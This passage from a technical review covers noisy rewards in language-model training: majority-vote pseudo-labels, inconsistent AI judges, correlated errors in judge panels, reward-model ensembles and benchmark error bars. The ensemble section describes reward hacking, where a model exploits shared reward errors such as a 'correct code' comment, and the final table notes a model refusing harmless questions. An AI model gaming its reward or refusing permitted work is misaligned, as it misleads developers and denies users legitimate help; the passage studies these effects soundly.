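*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives weak majorities a strong influence. If a fraction f of the attempts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives each rewarded attempt an advantage of √((1 - f)/f). This is 0.5 when 80% agree and 2 when 20% agree. The total push toward the majority answer is f times the advantage, or 0.4 in both cases, although an answer with 20% of the votes is much less likely to be right.

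The SCRL method rewards an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes answers with less than 12.5% of the votes, but only if the model was at least as uncertain while writing them as it was on average for that question. The uncertainty condition is meant to avoid penalizing rare answers that are correct.

With 32 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on the 2025 AIME problems when trained with SCRL, compared with 16.8% with TTRL. Its average over five benchmarks was also higher, at 49.3% compared with 41.6%, but most of that gain came from Minerva, where TTRL had failed. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL's average was only 1.6 points higher than TTRL's, and its Minerva score was 2.1 points lower. With 64 votes, the average gain shrank to 0.7 points. More votes make V smaller, which leaves fewer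 errors for abstention to correct.

Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when agreement is low. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. They designed it to limit the damage from V, and say that B generally can't be addressed without outside information. Qwen2.5-1.5B still collapsed on the 2025 AIME problems under their method.

Neither method would have helped with the vote of 18 to 10. The wrong answer had 56% of the votes and a lead of 25 points, so it would have easily passed both of SCRL's thresholds.

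### Checking with tools

Overturning such a majority requires evidence from outside the vote, which Liao and colleagues get by running code. A second model translates the calculations in each attempt into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt gets five votes instead of one.

Suppose six of the ten correct attempts pass, and two of the 18 wrong ones pass by mistake. The right answer then gets 6 × 5 + 4 = 34 votes and the wrong one gets 2 × 5 + 16 = 26, so the label changes to the right answer.

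This version beat TTRL in all fifteen comparisons, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. For the small Qwen2.5-Math model, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Many of the other gains were within the variation between runs. On the logic puzzles, where a solver can check an answer exactly, accuracy reached 78.5%, versus 48.6% under TTRL.

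The model that wrote the programs solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so the gain did not come from copying a stronger model's answers. Because its checks were right only 73.2% of the time, passing a check adds votes to an answer rather than deciding the outcome. Discarding every attempt that failed the check gave less reliable results. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the checker, the labels became less stable than those from a plain majority vote. The method also requires a task that a program can check. A bug diagnosis might qualify if a test can reproduce the fault, but an essay would not.

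### Learning to recognize a false majority

Shen and colleagues get the outside evidence from a small set of questions with known answers. Their method, TRUER, trains a second model, the rectifier, to judge whether a solution is correct. The training gives extra weight to cases where the vote is misleading, namely wrong answers that won and right answers that lost. The rectifier then stays fixed while the main model trains on other questions that have no answer key. For each of these questions, the rectifier examines one solution from the largest cluster. If it rejects that solution, it examines one from the second-largest, and if it rejects both, no attempt gets a reward.

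In the example of 18 to 10, a rectifier that correctly judged both solutions would move the reward from the 18 wrong attempts to the 10 correct ones. If the right answer were only the third most common, the rectifier could at best withhold the reward.

When Shen and colleagues applied both rules to the same 92,160 responses to MATH-500 problems, the majority vote assigned 5,100 incorrect rewards and the rectifier assigned 3,365. Rewards for wrong answers fell by 73%, but more correct answers also went unrewarded. Models trained with TRUER did better than those trained with TTRL in all nine configurations. In the one configuration they ran three times, Qwen3-1.7B on AMC problems, average accuracy was 55.4% with TTRL, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with the true answers as labels, so TRUER closed about half of the gap.

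The gain depended on training the rectifier with known answers. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached 20.2% with plain TTRL. With a rectifier of the same size, it reached 19.0% before the rectifier was trained on the 30 problems from 2025 and 21.5% after.

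## Repeated judgements and panels of judges

A vote over one model's answers doesn't remove the model's most frequent mistakes, because every answer comes from the same weights. Judging allows more variety, since a developer can ask one AI judge about the same patch several times, or ask several different models or several people.

### One judge, asked sixteen times

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured how consistently a judge model rates the same response. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of user requests. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, rated every response sixteen times on a scale from 1 to 10. The same response could get a 2 on one reading and a 10 on another. In the worst cases the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, close to the largest possible on this scale, which occurs when half the ratings are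 1 and half are 10.

The judge's instructions probably contributed, because they required the lowest rating for any response that broke a core requirement, such as factual accuracy. If the judge noticed a possible error on one reading and missed it on the next, the rating would jump from one end of the scale to the other.

Each of the sixteen readings also ranks the eight responses. Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The median over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, which corresponds to an average correlation between two readings of (16 × 0.614 - 1)/15, or 0.59. Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. Eight responses by one model to one prompt are often about equally good, so W can be low without the judge confusing excellent responses with terrible ones. But GRPO learns only from differences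 between responses to the same prompt, which this judge measures poorly.

### How one misreading changes a whole group

Suppose four of eight patches deserve a 6, and the other four, which add a useful test, deserve a 7. If the judge grades them all correctly, the standard deviation is 0.5, and GRPO gives the plain patches an advantage of -1 and the better ones +1. If the judge instead misreads one of the better patches and grades it 1, the average falls from 6.5 to 5.75 and the standard deviation rises to 1.85. The misread patch gets an advantage of -2.6, and the three remaining better patches fall from +1 to +0.7. The plain patches rise from -1 to +0.1, so training now makes them slightly more likely.

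ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, splits each rating into yes/no thresholds: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? It computes an advantage at each threshold k and adds them up:

A(i) = sum over k of w(k) × [pass(i,k) - share of the group that passes k] / standard deviation at k

Here pass(i,k) is 1 if rollout i has a rating of at least k and 0 otherwise. A threshold that every rollout passes, or every rollout fails, contributes nothing. The weights w(k) can all be 1, or they can be largest for thresholds that about half the group passes and smaller for thresholds below the group's median rating.

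In the example, only the threshold at 7 separates the better patches from the plain ones. The misread patch also fails the thresholds from 2 to 6, but the other seven patches all pass them and get the same bonus from them, so the difference between plain and better patches remains.

| Method | Four plain patches, graded 6 | Three better patches, graded 7 | Better patch, misread as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
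| GRPO, without the misreading | -1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| GRPO | +0.1 | +0.7 | -2.6 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +1.1 | +3.2 | -14.0 |
| ODRPO, median-based weights | -0.9 | +4.8 | -10.7 |

Patel and colleagues rescale the advantages over the whole batch afterwards, so only their relative sizes matter. With equal weights, the gap between plain and better patches is 2.1, almost the same as without the misreading, whereas under GRPO it shrinks to 0.5. The median-based weights also make the plain patches' advantage negative again, as it should be. Neither version removes the misread patch's penalty, which is about seven times the gap between the other patches with equal weights and about twice the gap with median-based weights, compared with about five times under GRPO.

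The training gains were small but consistent. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.9% on three benchmarks with GRPO, 47.8% with equally weighted thresholds and 48.1% with the median-based weights. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 44.2% to 44.9%. The thresholds need no extra judge calls, and training steps took no longer.

### Voting over repeated ratings

Another remedy is to ask the judge several times and use the most common rating as the reward. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1, 8, 16 and 32 ratings per rollout. They used MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with one rating per rollout won 53.2% of comparisons with its untrained version. Voting worked best with 16 ratings, which raised the win rate to 54.6%, and the score dipped at 32. The gain of 1.4 points took sixteen times as many judge calls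 and was smaller than the typical error of almost two points for a test of 805 prompts. ODRPO reached 57.2% with one rating and 59.8% with 32.

The gain is small partly because repeated readings don't remove the judge's fixed quirks. Using the most common rating also discards information from the other ratings. If six readings give 2, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the most common rating is 2, although the average is 5.7 and the median is 6.5.

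### Condorcet's jury theorem

Different models may have different quirks, so a panel could remove errors that a single judge repeats. The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose n voters, an odd number, choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each is right with probability p, and they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

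P(n) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n,k) p^k (1 - p)^(n - k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. For p = 0.68 it is 76% with three voters, 87% with nine and about 97% with 25.

Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters who are better than chance and whose mistakes are independent. AI judges are usually better than chance on average, but their mistakes are not independent, because a case that misleads one model tends to mislead the others too.

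### Nine judges with the information of two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of this failure on a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each test item pairs two sentences, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct. On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the judges' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

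For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.391. By the formula given earlier, the effective sample size of the nine judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Panels of five of these judges already averaged 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and then simulated a panel of judges with the same error rates but independent votes. The simulated panel reached 94.0% accuracy, while the real panel reached 72.0%. The real panel's best member, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8% alone.

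All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On 51 items all nine were wrong, though not always with the same label. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose between two explanations of an event, and in RewardBench, between two responses to a user. The table gives accuracy in percent.

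| Dataset | Effective sample size | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) | Dawid–Skene | Votes weighted by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

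Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items, not from the models. Kohli also drew ten human labels per item at random from the hundred. These draws are independent for any given item, yet on MNLI their effective sample size was only 5.8, because everyone errs more often on ambiguous items. The panel's 2.18 therefore looks less extreme compared with 5.8 than with nine. Of the 51 items that all the judges missed, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, so some of the judges' answers to them may be defensible.

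But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective sample size was only 2.67, and on RewardBench, where the correct choice is fixed in advance, it was 1.99. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' sampling made almost no difference. Letting the judges reason before answering lowered the effective sample size on MNLI to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes one model's mistakes more alike.

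### Why better vote counting failed

The last two columns of the table show attempts to get more accurate labels from the same votes. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, needs no answer key. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the labels, and repeats. It assumes that judges err independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. As a result, it overrates judges that make the same mistakes and gives their votes more weight. On MNLI, it did worse than a plain majority vote.

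Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy requires an answer key and raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. Kohli also tried weights that offset the correlations between judges, which raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. No set of weights can produce the right label if all nine judges give the same wrong one. Across the four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

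Changing the members of the panel had a larger effect. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the MNLI result. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the largest improvement, 1.3 points. Its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest of any pair. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different developers, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't ensure that their errors differ. With only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective sample size fell to 1.93.

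*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same three sentence datasets. By Kohli's measure, the effective sample size was still only 1.97 to 2.23. The paper also compared the panel's vote shares with the full distribution of human answers. The 32 models matched that distribution about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did.

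They then looked for better panels of five or seven judges, starting from the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two members raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. A weaker judge with different errors can add more to a panel than a strong one that makes the same errors as the rest. The gains in accuracy were small, though, and finding the right replacement requires items with known answers.

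### Better than the average judge

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) helped make panels popular with *Replacing Judges with Juries*, at a time when most evaluations relied on one large judge such as GPT-4. They found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards responses from its members' own model families.

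Kohli sees no contradiction between the nine-judge result and that of Verga and colleagues, because they compared panels with the average judge, while Kohli compared them with the best one. In Kohli's data, the nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points but only matched the best.

The best judge varies by task, and was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Developers need labelled examples to identify the best judge reliably, and without them a panel is safer than picking one judge blindly.

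The same pattern appears when models answer questions instead of judging. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3% of the questions, almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6% but six points below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

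Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them but that voting can't recover the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. Shared errors also don't account for all of the vote's shortfall against the best model, since the vote gives models with 58% accuracy as much weight as one with 90.5%. Some shared errors came from the test itself. Several of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models never received, and one had an inconsistent answer option.

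### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

A larger study suggests that shared errors are common across models and not particular to these panels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

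The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and unrelated people would also agree on those more often than chance. Tempting options can't explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A developer who builds a panel from the strongest available models therefore tends to select judges that make similar errors.

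Shared errors also bias the ranking of the models being evaluated. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. When the judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct, so each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. Each judge also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. Adding a second judge with the same misconceptions would not correct either bias.

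### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tried panels of reward models earlier, mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce responses that score well without being good. These panels, called ensembles, average the scores of several reward models trained on the same human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all their members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

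Scoring every response with ten reward models takes ten times as much computation as scoring it with one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single network. On a summarization task, an AI judge preferred the model trained with the merged network over one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Merging weights works only if the networks share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of such networks are less effective.

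Later theory explains the limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates two kinds of shared error. An error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally is harmless because it doesn't change which response scores highest. Averaging cancels errors specific to one judge, but a model can still exploit a shared error that favors some responses over others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble with a shared bias still converges, but to a model optimized for the biased average reward. If every reward model overrates patches with the comment "correct code", a larger ensemble will teach the model to write that comment more reliably.

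### Combining ratings from people

People's ratings also vary, though some of their disagreement reflects real differences of view. The aim may then be to learn how opinions are distributed, without assuming that one rating is correct. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked how many people this takes. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an eleven-point scale, then used ratings from up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19 had answered.

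The simple method, regularized averaging, moves the distribution of observed ratings part of the way towards a typical distribution, much like partial pooling. The alternative is a small neural network that learns from earlier questions how to combine the individual ratings. The network needed about 44% fewer people for the same accuracy with five-point ratings, and 54% fewer with eleven-point ratings. With yes/no ratings, it needed about 17 people to match an average over 18.

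This is because averaging discards some of the detail in the ratings. To estimate the share of people who would give at most a 2, the simple method checks only whether each observed rating is at most 2, so a 3 and a 5 count the same. The network can use the exact ratings and learn that a 3 from a harsh rater means something different from a 3 from a generous one. Averaging doesn't lose this kind of detail with yes/no ratings, because they don't contain it.

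This also suggests why a learned combination worked here when weighted votes failed for Kohli's judges. A network can learn and correct people's individual rating habits, but the judges chose between two or three labels and were often wrong about the same items.

The saving is smaller in practice. With loss functions closer to those used for training reward models, the network needed 29% fewer raters on a five-point scale. It also needs extra ratings for training. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues with 10,000 questions, averaging 20 ratings per question takes 200,000 ratings, while the network takes 160,000 (14 per question plus 20,000 for training), a saving of 20%. The example assumes that the same people rate every question, which is rarely true of large datasets.

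### Averaging over everyone who answered

Sometimes a developer has several people's answers but trains on one at a time. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied models that recommend films in response to requests on Reddit. An average of 5.3 people had replied to each request, mostly with different titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, has the model write eight lists of 20 films, picks one of those people, and rewards each list for every title it contains that this person named. A good list can therefore score zero because the method happened to pick someone with other tastes. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them.

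Rao–Blackwellization, named after the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, removes the noise from a random draw that has nothing to do with the quantity of interest. It replaces the result of a single draw with the average over all possible draws. Suppose one of five people named a certain film. If the method picks one person at random, a list with that film gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the reward has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. Averaging over all five people gives a reward of 0.2 every time.

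Averaging removes the variance in the whole update that comes from the choice of person, but leaves the variance that comes from the lists. ARIA's proof splits the variance in the same way, but ARIA pools different moves, so it can erase real differences in quality. Here the list stays the same whichever person the method picks, so averaging can't change the expected update.

That guarantee holds only if the rewards are not divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one list contains a film that one of 40 people named, and the other seven contain no film that anyone named. The averaged reward is 0.025 for the first list and 0 for the others, and after the division that single vote counts as much as if all 40 people had named the film. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule in their method, ReMaRk, which gives a reward of 1 to any title that at least one person named.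 This treats a film with one vote like a film with forty, but 88% of the titles had only one vote. ReMaRk also trains on every request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO uses a request once for every person who replied.

In ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step results in 25% to 53% as many training steps. At 2,000 steps, ReMaRk found 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more of the titles that people had named than the better of two versions that picked one person at a time. Pooling mattered more than the exact rule, since averaged rewards did as well as ReMaRk's in three repeated runs with the smallest model. Averaging Rank-GRPO's advantages over all the people, with nothing else changed, gained 0.9 points.

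The benefit was mostly faster training. When training continued until neither method improved, the lead for a 9-billion-parameter model shrank from 1.5 points to 0.1, although Rank-GRPO needed more than twice as many GPU-hours to reach that point. The random choice of person, like fresh scoring noise, averages out over a long enough training run.

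## Averaging repeated runs when measuring a model

A benchmark score is also an average, taken over many questions and sometimes over several attempts at each. Eight patches for one bug report show how often the coding model fixes that bug, but little about how well it would fix others. To measure its general ability, the developer collects 200 bug reports, has the model write eight patches for each, and tests every patch. The score is the share of patches that pass.

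If the developer repeated the whole exercise, the score would differ for two reasons. The model samples its answers, so it may fix a bug on one run and miss it on the next. The 200 bugs are also a sample, and another 200 might be easier or harder. Using an AI judge instead of the tests would add the judge's own errors.

### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose the model fixes bug i with probability p(i). One run either passes or fails, so its result has variance p(i)(1 - p(i)), and the average of K independent runs has variance p(i)(1 - p(i))/K. Let S, the sampling variance, be the mean of p(i)(1 - p(i)) over all bugs, and let V, the question variance, be the variance of p(i) between bugs. For N independently chosen questions with K runs each,

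variance of the score = (V + S/K) / N

Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on average, with V = 0.09 and S = 0.15. (For pass-or-fail results, V and S always add up to mean × (1 - mean), here 0.24.) With 200 bugs, the standard errors are as follows.

| Runs per bug | Standard error, for bugs in general | Standard error, for these 200 bugs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
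| 8 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 32 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0.021 | 0 |

Eight runs per bug cut the standard error in the middle column by a third. Further runs hardly help, because only a larger N reduces the error from question variance. Running 1,600 different bugs once each would take the same number of runs as running 200 bugs eight times each, and would give a standard error of 0.012. Developers still repeat questions because another run is usually easier to get than another good question.

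Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this formula and several related methods to language model evaluation. Miller recommends increasing K until S/K is much smaller than V. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, evaluators can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score, which removes the sampling variance.

The correct standard error is found by averaging the runs for each question, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of questions. Here it is 0.023. A common mistake is to treat all 1,600 results as independent, which gives 0.012. Runs at the same bug share its difficulty, so their results have a correlation of 0.09/0.24, or 0.375, and eight of them reduce noise only as much as 2.2 runs at different bugs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating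 Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates 20 tasks with 20 runs each and reports a standard error of 0.073 with the correct method and 0.025 when all results are treated as independent.

### When only these questions matter

The right-hand column of the table leaves out the question variance. That is correct when the developer cares only about these 200 bugs, for example because they are the backlog the model has to clear. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two other cases, a driving test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems. For most benchmarks, the questions are meant to measure a wider ability, so the error should include the question variance.

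*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all questions of the same kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary of the work by NIST, the US standards agency. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark questions, but it is not yet known whether it would be better on new ones.

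Generalized accuracy also requires questions that represent the wider population. More runs cannot correct a benchmark that contains too many easy bugs.

### Related questions

The formula assumes that the developer chose the questions independently. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage of text, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to miss several of the questions about it, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

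Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. (The clusters here are groups of questions rather than of outputs.) It adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × sum over pairs in the same group of (score i - mean)(score j - mean)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products average about zero and the sum has almost no effect. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one question.

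Miller found that the correction raised the standard error for Anthropic models from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems, each given in ten languages. The MGSM figures imply that its 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

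The same applies to the 200 bugs if they come from 20 programs, ten from each. If bugs in the same program have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the standard error with eight runs per bug rises from 0.023 to 0.032. That is almost as large as the standard error of 0.035 from a single run on each of 200 unrelated bugs.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

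Developers usually want to know which of two models is better, and for that they can remove much of the question variance. If both models attempt the same bugs, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes much less. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. With V and S the same for both models and a correlation c between their success rates on each question,

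variance of the difference = [2V(1 - c) + 2S/K] / N

Pairing reduces only the first term, because the two models' sampling noise is independent even on the same question, so pairing and repeated runs work best together. The table shows how many points apart two models must be for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The middle column continues the example, with c = 0.8 and eight runs where it says "averaged". The right-hand column gives Wang's figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

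| Comparison | 200 bugs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 9.6 | 11 |
| Paired, one run | 8.0 | 8 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 6.5 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 3.8 | 2–4 |

Wang also used this method to compare two training runs that began from the same model, testing both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. An unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Also averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance.

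### How large the two terms are in practice

Wang measured the noise from sampling model outputs and from the choice of questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the sampling noise was usually larger. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. Wang attributes this to how similar current models are, since models of similar overall ability tend to fail the same questions.

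A later table from the same project, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), covers 150 models on SWE-bench Verified. With one run per task, the difference between two models had a standard error of 1.9 points. The choice of tasks alone would give a standard error of only 0.22, and the rest came from randomness between runs (the two combine as squares). A lead from single runs must therefore be at least about 3.7 points to be significant, while unlimited runs would lower that threshold to 0.4. The contribution from tasks can be this small only if the models succeed at nearly the same rate on each task, so less similar models would need a larger lead. The table also omits the correction for related tasks, which would raise both figures.

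Wang offers a rule of thumb for leaderboard readers, who seldom see results for individual questions. With one run per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The rule fails for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured sampling noise by running twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median level of noise, reliably detecting a true improvement of two points takes nine runs per model, and detecting one point takes 36. Because every run used the same 500 tasks, these run counts account only for sampling noise.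 They are enough to establish which model is better on those tasks, but not on software bugs in general.

### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against trying to avoid sampling noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then V is 1/12 and S is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. S falls to zero, but V, which repeated runs cannot reduce, rises to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

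Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from sampling the model's answers at 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Setting an agent's temperature to zero doesn't make its runs identical, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two temperature-zero runs on a bug in the web framework Django that began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. A temperature of zero can also change the ability being measured. It lowered one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

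### What the mean hides

Averaging repeated runs also discards information about how consistent a model is. A model that always fixes the same 60% of bugs and never fixes the rest has the same expected average as a model with a 60% chance of fixing each bug.

| | Always fixes 60% of bugs | 60% chance on every bug |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| At least one success in eight runs | 0.60 | 0.999 |
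| Success in all eight runs | 0.60 | 0.017 |

Researchers call the second row pass@k and the third pass^k, with k = 8 here. The three rows agree for the first model because all its variance is between questions, and they differ for the second because all its variance comes from sampling. In data from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with small tables of data and one with logical arguments. The models were more consistent on individual table questions, but those questions differed more from one another.

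The average can even be a score that no run received. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on three attempts at the same expense-reimbursement task. Its mean score was 0.30, which is three times its usual result and less than half its best.

To estimate these measures from n runs with c successes, one takes every possible set of k runs and counts how many sets qualify:

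pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If six of eight runs succeed, the estimate of pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed, is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives 0.32. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this second method gives estimates that are too high on average because it counts some runs more than once. One must also compute the chance of succeeding every time, or at least once, for each question before averaging. An agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that chance of being solved, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The real figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because some tasks were much easier for the agent than others.

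### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the strict measure to questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The test has 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family differ in names, layout or details but are meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. A model's family score is the probability that sixteen answers, four to each question, are all correct. The table gives percentages for the five best models and one other.

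| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question, all correct | Sixteen answers to one family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The top five averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, although each answered at least one question correctly in every family. Small differences in the first column become large ones in the last. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on whole families, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

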